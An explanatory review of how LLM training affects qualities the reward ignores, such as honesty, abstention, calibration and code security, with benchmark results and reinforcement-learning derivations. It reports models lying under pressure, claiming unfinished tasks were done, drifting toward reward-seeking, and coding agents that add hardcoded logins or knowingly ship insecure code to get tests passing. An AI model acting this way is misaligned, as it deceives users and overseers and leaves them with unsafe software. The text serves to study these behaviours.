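Anthropic's models improved mostly by answering more questions correctly. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, correct answers rose by 31 points, while wrong answers fell by only about 7. Although Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers overall, it is more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Part of that increase could arise because the questions Fable 5.1 still misses may be those where a wrong answer looks especially plausible. Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1, roughly 53% at most, since its accuracy is no higher than 66%.

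Google's models changed in the opposite way. By these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon answers only slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it answers about 5% wrongly instead of 40%. The change of questions makes the comparison inexact, but it can't plausibly explain the fall in hallucination rate from 88% to 11%, because removing easy questions should make a test harder. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is even lower, at 4%. OpenAI's models showed no improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra did better, since its index of 44 and accuracy of at most 65% imply a hallucination rate of about 60% or lower.

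So readiness to admit ignorance has risen sharply in Google's models and recently in OpenAI's, but for most of this period it fell in Anthropic's. Anthropic found the same latest change in its own tests on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which it reports in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same network with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, had already noted that Fable 5 came first on accuracy and on the index but 15th on avoiding hallucinations.

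Size doesn't explain which models abstain. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. A low rate alone is no great achievement, because a model can reach it by declining to answer almost everything. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate is more impressive because the model also answered more than half of the questions correctly.

### Saying what the model represents as false

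A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience is usually a mistake rather than a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to measure lying separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and the researchers call the answer the model gives consistently its belief.

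An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and a belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. A model can therefore be wrong but honest, or well informed and dishonest. A language model extracts the claims from the answers, and the automatic results matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

Among ten well-known models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). They also tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60.

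The negative correlation probably overstates the harm from scale. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model gains from evasive answers and from cases where it has no consistent belief to contradict. A weak model that knows little has fewer chances to lie. Larger models are also often newer and have had different post-training, and Ren and colleagues suspect that design decisions and fine-tuning account for the better scores. There is good evidence that more computing power did not make models honest by itself, but weaker evidence that it made them dishonest.

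Claude models have since improved on this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate implies an honesty score of about 73%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The later figures cover only the public examples, so the comparison with 2025 is loose, but the difference is large.

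The improvement did not last in Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports scored lower on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt told it to, Mythos 5.1 wrote more often than those models that the moon landing was fake or that aliens had built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but judged that they did little harm. MASK therefore counts some compliance with instructions as lying, and people may disagree about whether a model should refuse to write that the moon landing was fake. However, a customer who reads the output without seeing the instruction would still be misled.

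Other kinds of honesty improved in the same release. Anthropic had models carry out about 4,100 simulated investigations of Mythos 5.1's behaviour. Compared with previous Claude models, it less often claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't, and less often invented the contents of files or users' requests. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 abstained less, lied more under pressure and reported its own work more accurately, and a single honesty score would hide these differences.

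### Confidence in an answer, and in the security of code

Early findings on calibration were encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that larger models did this better. In 2023 OpenAI published graphs showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the graphs, which fit their theory that pretraining penalizes miscalibration but a right-or-wrong reward does not. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

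A reliable warning that code may be insecure would be a useful form of calibration for a programmer. After writing the logging function that lets an attacker forge entries, a model might put the chance that the function is secure at 20%, which would prompt a careful review, or at 90%, which would not. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested this kind of calibration in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks. They then asked each model, in a separate request, how likely its code was to be secure, and checked the answers by running functional tests and attacks on the code.

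Their main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the programs into ten groups by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages these differences according to group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i)-\text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

*B<sub>i</sub>* is the set of programs in group *i*, and *N* is the total number of programs. If a model is 90% confident that each of ten functions is secure, but only three are, the error is 0.6.

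| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error | At least 80% confident, but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38% |

All three models were far too confident. However, the security question told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, while Siddiq and colleagues counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore be right that its code would resist attack and still count as overconfident because the code failed a functional test. Calibration did improve when they left out those programs. A second set of results in the paper, for the same tasks, has errors of about 0.41, 0.16 and 0.24. Both sets show overconfidence, but its size is uncertain.

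The models were even more overconfident about whether their code worked, with errors of about 0.57, 0.43 and 0.77. Functional tests reward working code but not accurate estimates of whether it works, so rewarding working code did not make the models well calibrated about it.

Siddiq and colleagues also gave the models 125 tasks in real projects. Calibration errors were between 0.70 and 0.73, and in 70% to 83% of cases a model was at least 80% confident in an insecure result. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of whole projects, but the models also had to repair a known vulnerability instead of writing new code, and a failed repair counted as insecure. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger project from the difficulty of the repair. It also can't show a trend, because it compares three models from different developers, none of them among the strongest of 2026.

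## What does theory predict for a quality that the reward ignores?

Some unrewarded qualities have improved, some have not changed and some have declined. A theory of training should explain when to expect each result. The expected result depends on the kind of training, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Imitation copies faults at the rate of the training text

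Suppose that programmers who write a certain function make it secure 60% of the time. In pretraining, a model loses points according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If programmers write program *y* with frequency *p*(*y*) and the model gives it probability *q*(*y*), the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

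*H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable the programmers are, which the model can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it is zero only when the two match. A model therefore scores best if it writes the secure version exactly 60% of the time, and worse if it always does.

More parameters or more data bring *q* closer to *p*, but that doesn't necessarily make the code safer. A better imitator would write the secure version more often than a small model that wrote it 50% of the time, but less often than a small model that wrote it 70% of the time.

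A better imitator should also make more use of context, because careful code tends to follow careful code and secure code tends to follow a request for security. One group of CWEval tasks asks for code that unpacks an archive, which is dangerous if a file can land outside the intended folder. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that C and C++ programs copied the prompt's extraction example, which lacked a path check. The Go prompt had no such example, and most Go programs included a check. Vechev's agents similarly followed insecure code from elsewhere in a project.

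So imitation predicts no improvement by default, but it allows for a model that writes much safer code when asked. Developers can also change the 60% that the model learns to match by removing insecure code from the training text.

Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to imitate examples, but the examples are selected. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used test cases to filter solutions written by another model. These tests do not distinguish secure working solutions from insecure ones, so for any given problem, filtering does not change the expected share of secure solutions among the working ones.

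### Why a reward for working code can leave its security unchanged

Reinforcement learning can move a model away from the frequencies it learned by imitation. Many training recipes limit this movement by penalising the model for departing from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt *x*, training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

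$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, with a multiplier λ, and sets the derivative for each output to zero:

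$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for π gives the optimum, where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

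Now suppose the reward is 1 for any output that works and 0 for any other. Every working output to the prompt has its probability multiplied by the same number, *e*<sup>1/β</sup>/*Z*(*x*). That number cancels when we look only at working outputs:

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x,\text{works})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z(x)}{\sum_{y'\text{ works}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z(x)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x,\text{works})$$

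Training does not change the mix of working outputs, so it does not change the conditional vulnerability rate or any other property of those outputs, such as their length or erosion. For example, if a reference model writes working code half the time and 60% of that code is secure, 60% of the working code will still be secure after training.

| | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working | Secure share of working code |
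|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 60% |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 60% | 40% | Almost 0% | 60% |

Secure output and the functionality-security gap both double.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. Two working programs have the same evidence in their favor, so their relative odds don't change. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the formula is the same whether the reward comes from a program or from human preferences. If the people comparing responses never consider security, and nothing they do consider correlates with it, preference training also leaves the mix of secure and insecure code unchanged.

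### A small link to the reward changes the result

Few rewards are perfectly indifferent to security. Suppose that secure working outputs earn *d* more reward than insecure ones, where *d* may be negative. If *s* is the secure share of working code in the reference model, the share *s*\* at the optimum follows from

$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*}=\frac{s}{1-s}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d}{\beta}\right)$$

Starting from 60%, this gives:

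| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code loses 0.05 of reward | 58% | 36% | 1% |
| No difference in reward | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Secure code earns 0.05 more | 62% | 80% | Over 99% |

With β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.05 lowers the secure share to about 36% or raises it to about 80%. A flat share is therefore a special case between decline and spillover. It occurs only if the reward has no link to security or the penalty is strong enough to outweigh that link.

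Ordinary test suites can easily create links of this size. If the reward is the share of tests passed and one of the logging function's twenty tests expects a two-line message to stay unaltered, removing newlines lowers the reward by 0.05. A function that looks up customers in a database could create a link in the other direction if one of its twenty tests uses the name O'Brien. The apostrophe ends the text too early when code pastes the name into the database command, but code that passes the name separately avoids this error and also resists SQL injection.

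This may partly explain why Veracode's pass rates are so much higher for SQL injection than for log injection. The training text may also contain more safe database code than safe logging code, and pass rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

The effect also depends on how common the quality is at the start. The advantage that raises a share of 60% to 80% raises a share of 1% only to about 3%, and an output that the reference model never produces stays at zero. A weak spillover would therefore do little to reduce log injection, where secure code is so rare.

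### What the derivation leaves out

The result holds for each prompt separately, so a figure pooled over many prompts can change even when the share of working solutions that are secure stays the same on every prompt. Suppose users request two tasks equally often. The reference model solves the easy task 90% of the time, and 80% of those solutions are secure. It solves the hard task 10% of the time, and 20% of those solutions are secure. Overall, 74% of its working code is secure. If training raises the success rate on both tasks to nearly 100% and the secure share on each task stays the same, the overall share falls to about 50%. If instead 20% of the easy task's solutions and 80% of the hard task's were secure, the overall share would rise from 26% to about 50%.

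Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof that the value of the training objective for any π is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

so the shortfall from the best possible value is β times the divergence from the optimum. With β = 0.05, a model whose code all works but whose secure share has drifted from 60% to 36% falls short by only about 0.006, on a scale where working code earns 1. The objective prefers the old mix, but so weakly that noise in training could easily move it.

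Many recent recipes drop the penalty. Every mix of working outputs then earns the same reward, so the path that training takes determines which mix the model ends up with. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) simulates a simple model without a penalty, in which each possible output has a number that determines its probability. When an attempt scores above its group's average, training raises that output's number. Common outputs are sampled more often, so training raises their numbers more often.

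If the secure and insecure versions in the example above are each treated as a single output, this rule raises the reference model's secure share of working code from 60% to about 83% by the time 99% of outputs work. If the share had started at 40%, it would have fallen to about 17%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In reality, thousands of different programs can be secure, and the rule favours whichever individual programs are most common, so the total secure share could rise or fall.

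The derivation also assumes that training can set each prompt's probabilities separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behavior rewarded on one prompt can spread to others.

### Traits that spread along with the reward

Soubki and colleagues show how far such a habit can spread. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint in the prompt, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hint was right during training, then tested the models on 512 questions where it was always wrong.

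Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When training hints were right 25% of the time or less, or when there were no hints, the effect of a wrong hint was close to zero at the end. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it doesn't increase the reward.

The formula for the optimum, applied to each test question separately, would predict that following a wrong hint becomes rarer, because it earns no reward. It became nearly universal instead because the network had learned one habit for all questions. A habit of checking input carefully could spread in the same way from tasks where tests reward it to tasks where no test does, and so could a habit of pasting input straight into the output.

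Soubki and colleagues call a trait that changes in this way a hitchhiker. Their comparison is with the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and curled tails. They describe the change with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an output, *T* the model's average amount, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. Then

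$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The last term covers changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for a property such as security, because an insecure program is insecure whichever version of the model wrote it. That leaves only the covariance, so a trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it tend to gain probability. In the flat case derived above, all working outputs to a prompt gain probability by the same factor, so the covariance among them is zero.

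The researchers also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Five features with no initial link to correctness stayed close to their starting levels overall. This matches the pattern of decline, no change and spillover, though the run lasted only 20 training steps. The linked features levelled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept rising, so a score can keep rising without further changing the traits linked to it.

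In this experiment, the Price equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. This shows that the sampling method is accurate, but it doesn't confirm a theory of which traits will spread, because the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities. Soubki and colleagues say that it explains changes after the fact and doesn't forecast them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces "Trait Selection Decomposition", a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and produces it.

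The reasoning is that a habit useful in only one environment is reinforced only when that environment comes up, while a general habit is reinforced in every environment. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking won out when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

Under this prediction, an unrewarded quality might or might not improve. General carefulness would improve security even where no test checks it, but a general habit of doing whatever passes the tests would improve security only where the tests check for it.

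The evidence that reward-seeking spreads is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on one model family, but it suggests that whether a trait spreads depends on the training recipe, and that verifiable rewards do not always cause it to spread.

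### Theories that predict decline

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper, considers an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. For example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The model assumes that workers do a moderate amount of every task without being paid for it, and that they shift their effort toward the tasks that are paid.

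Let *a* be effort on the measured task, *b* effort on the unmeasured one, *C*(*a*, *b*) the personal cost of that effort to the worker, and α the pay per unit of *a*. In a version without uncertainty, the worker raises *a* until its marginal cost equals α, and raises *b* until its marginal cost is zero. Differentiating those two conditions gives the effect of higher pay on the unmeasured task, with subscripts for derivatives:

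$$\frac{db}{d\alpha}=-\frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa}C_{bb}-C_{ab}^2}$$

The denominator is positive, so the direction of the effect depends on *C<sub>ab</sub>*, which measures how work on one task changes the cost of further work on the other. If it raises that cost, the unmeasured task gets less effort. If it leaves the cost unchanged, effort on the unmeasured task stays the same, and if it lowers the cost, that effort rises. In the extreme case where only total effort matters to the worker, any pay for the measured task draws all effort to it, and an employer who needs both tasks may do best to pay a fixed wage.

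In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the penalty corresponds to the worker's cost. Keeping the old mix of secure and insecure programs is the way to produce more working code with the smallest penalty, so the costs are independent and the economic model matches the flat result. In real training, qualities can also compete for limited resources such as output length, running time or network capacity. Orlanski and colleagues' experiment shows some sign of this, since instructions to write tidier code reduced the number of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed all tests. But removing a newline from a message takes one short operation, so competition for effort is a poor explanation of log injection.

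*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values many attributes of the world, all of which compete for the same limited resources. The agent's reward includes only some of these attributes, and the agent optimises it indefinitely, with nothing to keep it near its starting point. Resources still invested in an omitted attribute could go towards a higher reward, so the agent eventually reduces every such attribute to its minimum. If there is no minimum, then under conditions the paper specifies, the person's welfare falls without limit.

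This theoretical model predicts a steep decline, but the findings on code mostly contradict it. Every family of AI models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested now writes more secure code than it used to. The theory's assumptions probably explain the mismatch, because many programs can be secure without losing functionality, and developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. In the theoretical model, an attribute can stay unchanged only if training stops early or if the attribute doesn't compete for resources, which the model rules out.

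In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy for the true goal "unhackable" if raising the proxy score can never lower the score on the true goal. They prove that when an agent can choose among all possible behaviours, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two rates all behaviours equally. Exceptions exist when the agent has a finite set of behaviours to choose from.

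By this standard, the share of code that works is a hackable proxy for the share that is both working and secure. A model that writes working code 60% of the time, with half of it secure, scores higher on the proxy than one that writes working code 50% of the time, with all of it secure. But only 30% of the first model's code is both working and secure, compared with 50% of the second's. However, the theorem shows only that the proxy score can rise while the true score falls. Training might never cause this, and in the flat case derived above, it can't. Training that follows the formula from a weak reward to a strong one raises the share of working code on each prompt and keeps the secure fraction of that code constant, so the amount of code that is both working and secure can only rise.

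*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) predicts that a quality the reward ignores will vary from one training run to the next, but gives no reason for its average to rise or fall. The researchers trained image classifiers and other models several times, changing only details such as the random seed. The resulting models had nearly identical scores on ordinary test data but differed far more on stress tests, such as blurred or pixelated images. The prediction assumes that many different models can reach the same test score and that nothing in the training process selects among them by the quality in question.

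Some of the less regular findings look like this, such as the sudden jump in Claude's out-of-bounds reads and the way quality eroded differently in GPT and Opus models. But those releases differ in much more than a random seed, so deliberate choices by the developers could also explain them.

### A test on Google's models

Google's flagship models offer a simple test of the flat prediction. If the conditional vulnerability rate had stayed constant from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, their gap for single attempts would have widened to about 0.42, but it ended at 0.28. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The *p*-value that Santos de Moura and colleagues report for the change, 0.486, implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the predicted widening is more than three standard errors from the measured change.

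The flat prediction fails here, at least for the benchmark as a whole. A very small link between security and the reward could explain this. With β = 0.05 and the same reference model throughout, secure code would need a reward advantage of only about 0.03 to reduce the insecure share of working code as much as it fell. But Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from Gemini 1.5 Pro in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, and Google may have rewarded security directly. A test could isolate the reward's effect by measuring the same model before and after a reinforcement learning stage with a known scoring rule.

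The results for individual weaknesses suggest that a single prediction for "security" was unlikely to hold. Code from Google's models became safer overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models in the study. This is an arithmetic error in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Eval injection, where a program runs a user's text as code, had also nearly disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro but returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

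## Is the missing reward really the cause?

If the reward neither encourages nor discourages insecure code, a model's habit of writing it must come from somewhere else and may persist for reasons unrelated to the reward. There are four main rival explanations: the model may not know how to write more secure code, its training text may have taught it bad habits, the user may never have asked for security, or the test results may be wrong.

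| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| No reward for the quality | The model does better on request but not by default, and adding a reward changes the default |
| Missing knowledge | Neither requests nor repeated attempts help |
| Bad habits from the training text | Faults follow the conventions of each language and library, and models from different developers share them |
| Nobody asked | A general request removes most of the fault |
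| Faulty measurement | The fault shrinks as the tests improve |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Bad habits and a missing reward are especially compatible, because a model would pick up the habit by imitation and a reward that doesn't measure the quality would fail to remove it. Both explanations, and the idea that nobody asked, predict that a model will do better on request. So if a prompt improves security, that is good evidence against ignorance but poor evidence that a missing reward is the cause.

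### Models know more than their code shows

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found previously unknown flaws in long-established software, including the operating system OpenBSD. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) studied the security of code that agents write themselves. They had Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) build the same web application in six steps, from logins and file uploads to production settings. Each agent built it three times in each of two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js. The prompts described the features but left many security choices open.

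Ong and Vikati then ran 33 exploit tests on each finished application. Twenty-five covered requirements in the prompts, and the other eight covered protections that nobody had requested. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts or set any of the three tested security headers, which enable browser defenses against certain attacks. Only three rejected a one-letter password. But all 12 kept attackers from reaching files outside the intended folder and from finding out which users exist. Claude Code passed 41.7% of the tests for unrequested protections, and Codex passed 39.6%.

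These models had very likely learned about limits on login attempts. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, found that current models broadly understand secure coding concepts. Knowledge still makes some difference. Across ten models, those that knew more about security also wrote more code that was both working and secure, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on a benchmark of web applications. Part of this link may reflect general ability, because a more capable model would score higher on both.

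The contrast with Mythos Preview is also less direct than it seems, because a different model found the flaws in OpenBSD, and searching finished code for flaws is a different task from avoiding them while building something else.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models have knowledge that they do not use. Its tool, BRACE, uses a language model to predict which CWE weaknesses a coding task is likely to lead to. BRACE then adds those weaknesses, with standard descriptions and remedies, to the prompt of the model that writes the code.

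On a set of short coding requests, six commercial models wrote safe code 21.8% of the time when the request didn't mention security, 84.3% when it asked for secure code, and 95.4% with BRACE. Four smaller open-weight models wrote safe code 33.9% of the time when asked for it and 91.2% with BRACE. Giving them randomly chosen weaknesses instead raised the rate only to 44.2%, so most of the gain did not come from the extra security text. When they were given the names and numbers of the relevant weaknesses, with no explanation or remedy, the rate was 88.0%. The models must already have known how to avoid these weaknesses, since a name alone doesn't explain how.

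The 21.8% figure is probably too pessimistic, because some of the requests explicitly call for an unsafe operation. A small language model also judged the code without running it, and agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated programs. Xu and colleagues found a smaller but more trustworthy effect on CWEval, which runs both functional tests and attacks. With ten attempts per task, six open-weight models had an average gap between working and secure code of 31 points by default, 19 with a general request and 9 with BRACE.

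BRACE also shows that a model able to prevent an attack can still fail to detect that its own code is vulnerable to it. When the open-weight models had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts, only 54.9% of the results were safe.

### What repeated attempts show

Suppose a model's code for a task always works, and each attempt has a 20% chance of being secure. With one attempt, the gap between the rates of working and secure code is 80 percentage points. With 50 attempts, the gap practically disappears because at least one attempt will almost certainly be secure. So if a model's gap is smaller at 50 attempts than at one, there are some tasks where the problem is its default behavior, because it can solve them securely but usually doesn't.

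In the tests by Cannavale and colleagues, ten attempts narrowed the gap only from 14 points to 10 for GPT-5.2 and from 29.6 to 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. Similarly, in *HardSecBench* (2026), which tests code for designing computer chips, five attempts raised functional scores, but security scores for most models rose only marginally because the working versions kept repeating the same weaknesses.

The gap that remains could come from inability or from a very strong habit. If a model writes the secure version 1% of the time, it will fail to write it even once in about 60% of 50-attempt runs. Repeated attempts can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Models probably leave code open to log injection out of habit, since the fix is so easy.

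### When the user does ask

If models write insecure code only because nobody mentions security, a reminder should be enough. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, tested three kinds of prompt on complete web backends, the part of an application that runs on the server. Their benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 frameworks, and experts wrote the attacks. One prompt didn't mention security, another told the model to follow security best practices, and a third listed the exact risks of each application with instructions to avoid them. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the 392 tasks:

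| Reminder | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 39% |
| General | 45.5% | 34.5% | 24% |
| Exact list of risks | 41.0% | 35.4% | 14% |

The exact list cut the insecure share by almost two thirds, but it raised the share of working, secure programs by only 2.5 points. On balance, most of the insecure programs that disappeared were replaced by ones that didn't work. Secure programs were on average only 5% longer than insecure ones, so length was not the obstacle. Vero and colleagues suggest that models may already have the knowledge they need, but that overstates the ability of this model, which could avoid the risks or build the application more easily than it could do both.

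Reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved considerably with just the general reminder and lost much less working code. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, also did better. When Xu and colleagues ran it on BaxBench, BRACE raised the share of its code that was both working and secure from 33.8% to 42.2%, while the share that worked fell only from 65.9% to 62.0%.

Hints helped much less on SusVibes. Naming the type of weakness to avoid reduced the insecure share of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions only from 79% to 73%. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before starting, the insecure share fell to 71%, but the share of tasks with working solutions also fell, from 57.0% to 50.0%.

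The agent picked about seven weaknesses per task, although most tasks have only one. Even for its insecure solutions, its picks included 56% of the weaknesses that mattered. So it often named the danger without preventing it, perhaps because naming a timing attack is much easier than finding the line in Django that permits one. Later models do much better on the same tasks, even when recalled fixes are excluded, which suggests that Claude 4 Sonnet failed partly because it lacked skill, and not only because it lacked a reminder.

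Detailed security guidance makes code safer than a bare request for security does. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, gave eight models 1,350 pairs of prompts, with detailed security guidance in only one prompt of each pair. Without it, every model's code was vulnerable more than 56% of the time. The guidance reduced vulnerability by 37% for Qwen3-4B, the least improved model, and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Their printed example of a prompt without the guidance still tells the model to make sure the code is secure, so the comparison is between a vague request and a specific one. When the requested function conflicted with good security practice, the guidance worsened up to 19% of outputs.

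The wording of a request can affect how often agents introduce vulnerabilities, even if it never mentions security. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents redid work that had once introduced a vulnerability. With a short prompt, they reintroduced it in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped (23.8%), and a longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues observed that agents followed the detailed instructions more literally and used their own judgement less.

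The lack of an explicit request therefore explains part of the problem, but it is not fully separate from the missing reward. A competent programmer protects passwords without being told to, because the job implies it. How a model interprets a request depends on its training, and a model that had been penalized for every unprotected password would probably treat protection as part of the task.

### Why agents shipped flaws in real applications

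Deng and colleagues also tried to work out how each vulnerability in their audit of agent-built applications arose. Two of them independently read the vulnerable code, its history and its comments, then grouped the causes into three classes.

| Class | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge defects | 63.4% | The code omits a protection that the request didn't spell out |
| Objective defects | 23.1% | The agent weakens security to get a demonstration working or make an error go away |
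| Memory defects | 13.5% | The agent protects new parts of the program but not old ones, or never finishes a temporary solution |

The objective defects look most like the result of rewarding working code. In one case, an agent got past a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password. The immediate cause of the memory defects is different: agents lose track of unfinished work in a long project. One login page accepted any password because the agent had left a note to add the check later and never did. A reward might still make agents more careful about such notes.

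"Knowledge defects" is a misleading name for the largest class. Most of the class, and 55.5% of all vulnerabilities, are violations of what the researchers call hidden security rules, such as checking input before using it. In the replay experiment, agents broke such rules in 16 of 66 runs with the short prompt and in 4 of 66 when the prompt asked for production-ready code. That phrase gives no information about security, so the agents must have already known the rules in most of the cases where they broke them.

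In 90 of the 434 replay runs that reintroduced a vulnerability (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing the problem. Such code still passes the functional tests. The other 344 runs don't establish that the agent was unaware of the risk, since it may not have written down everything it knew.

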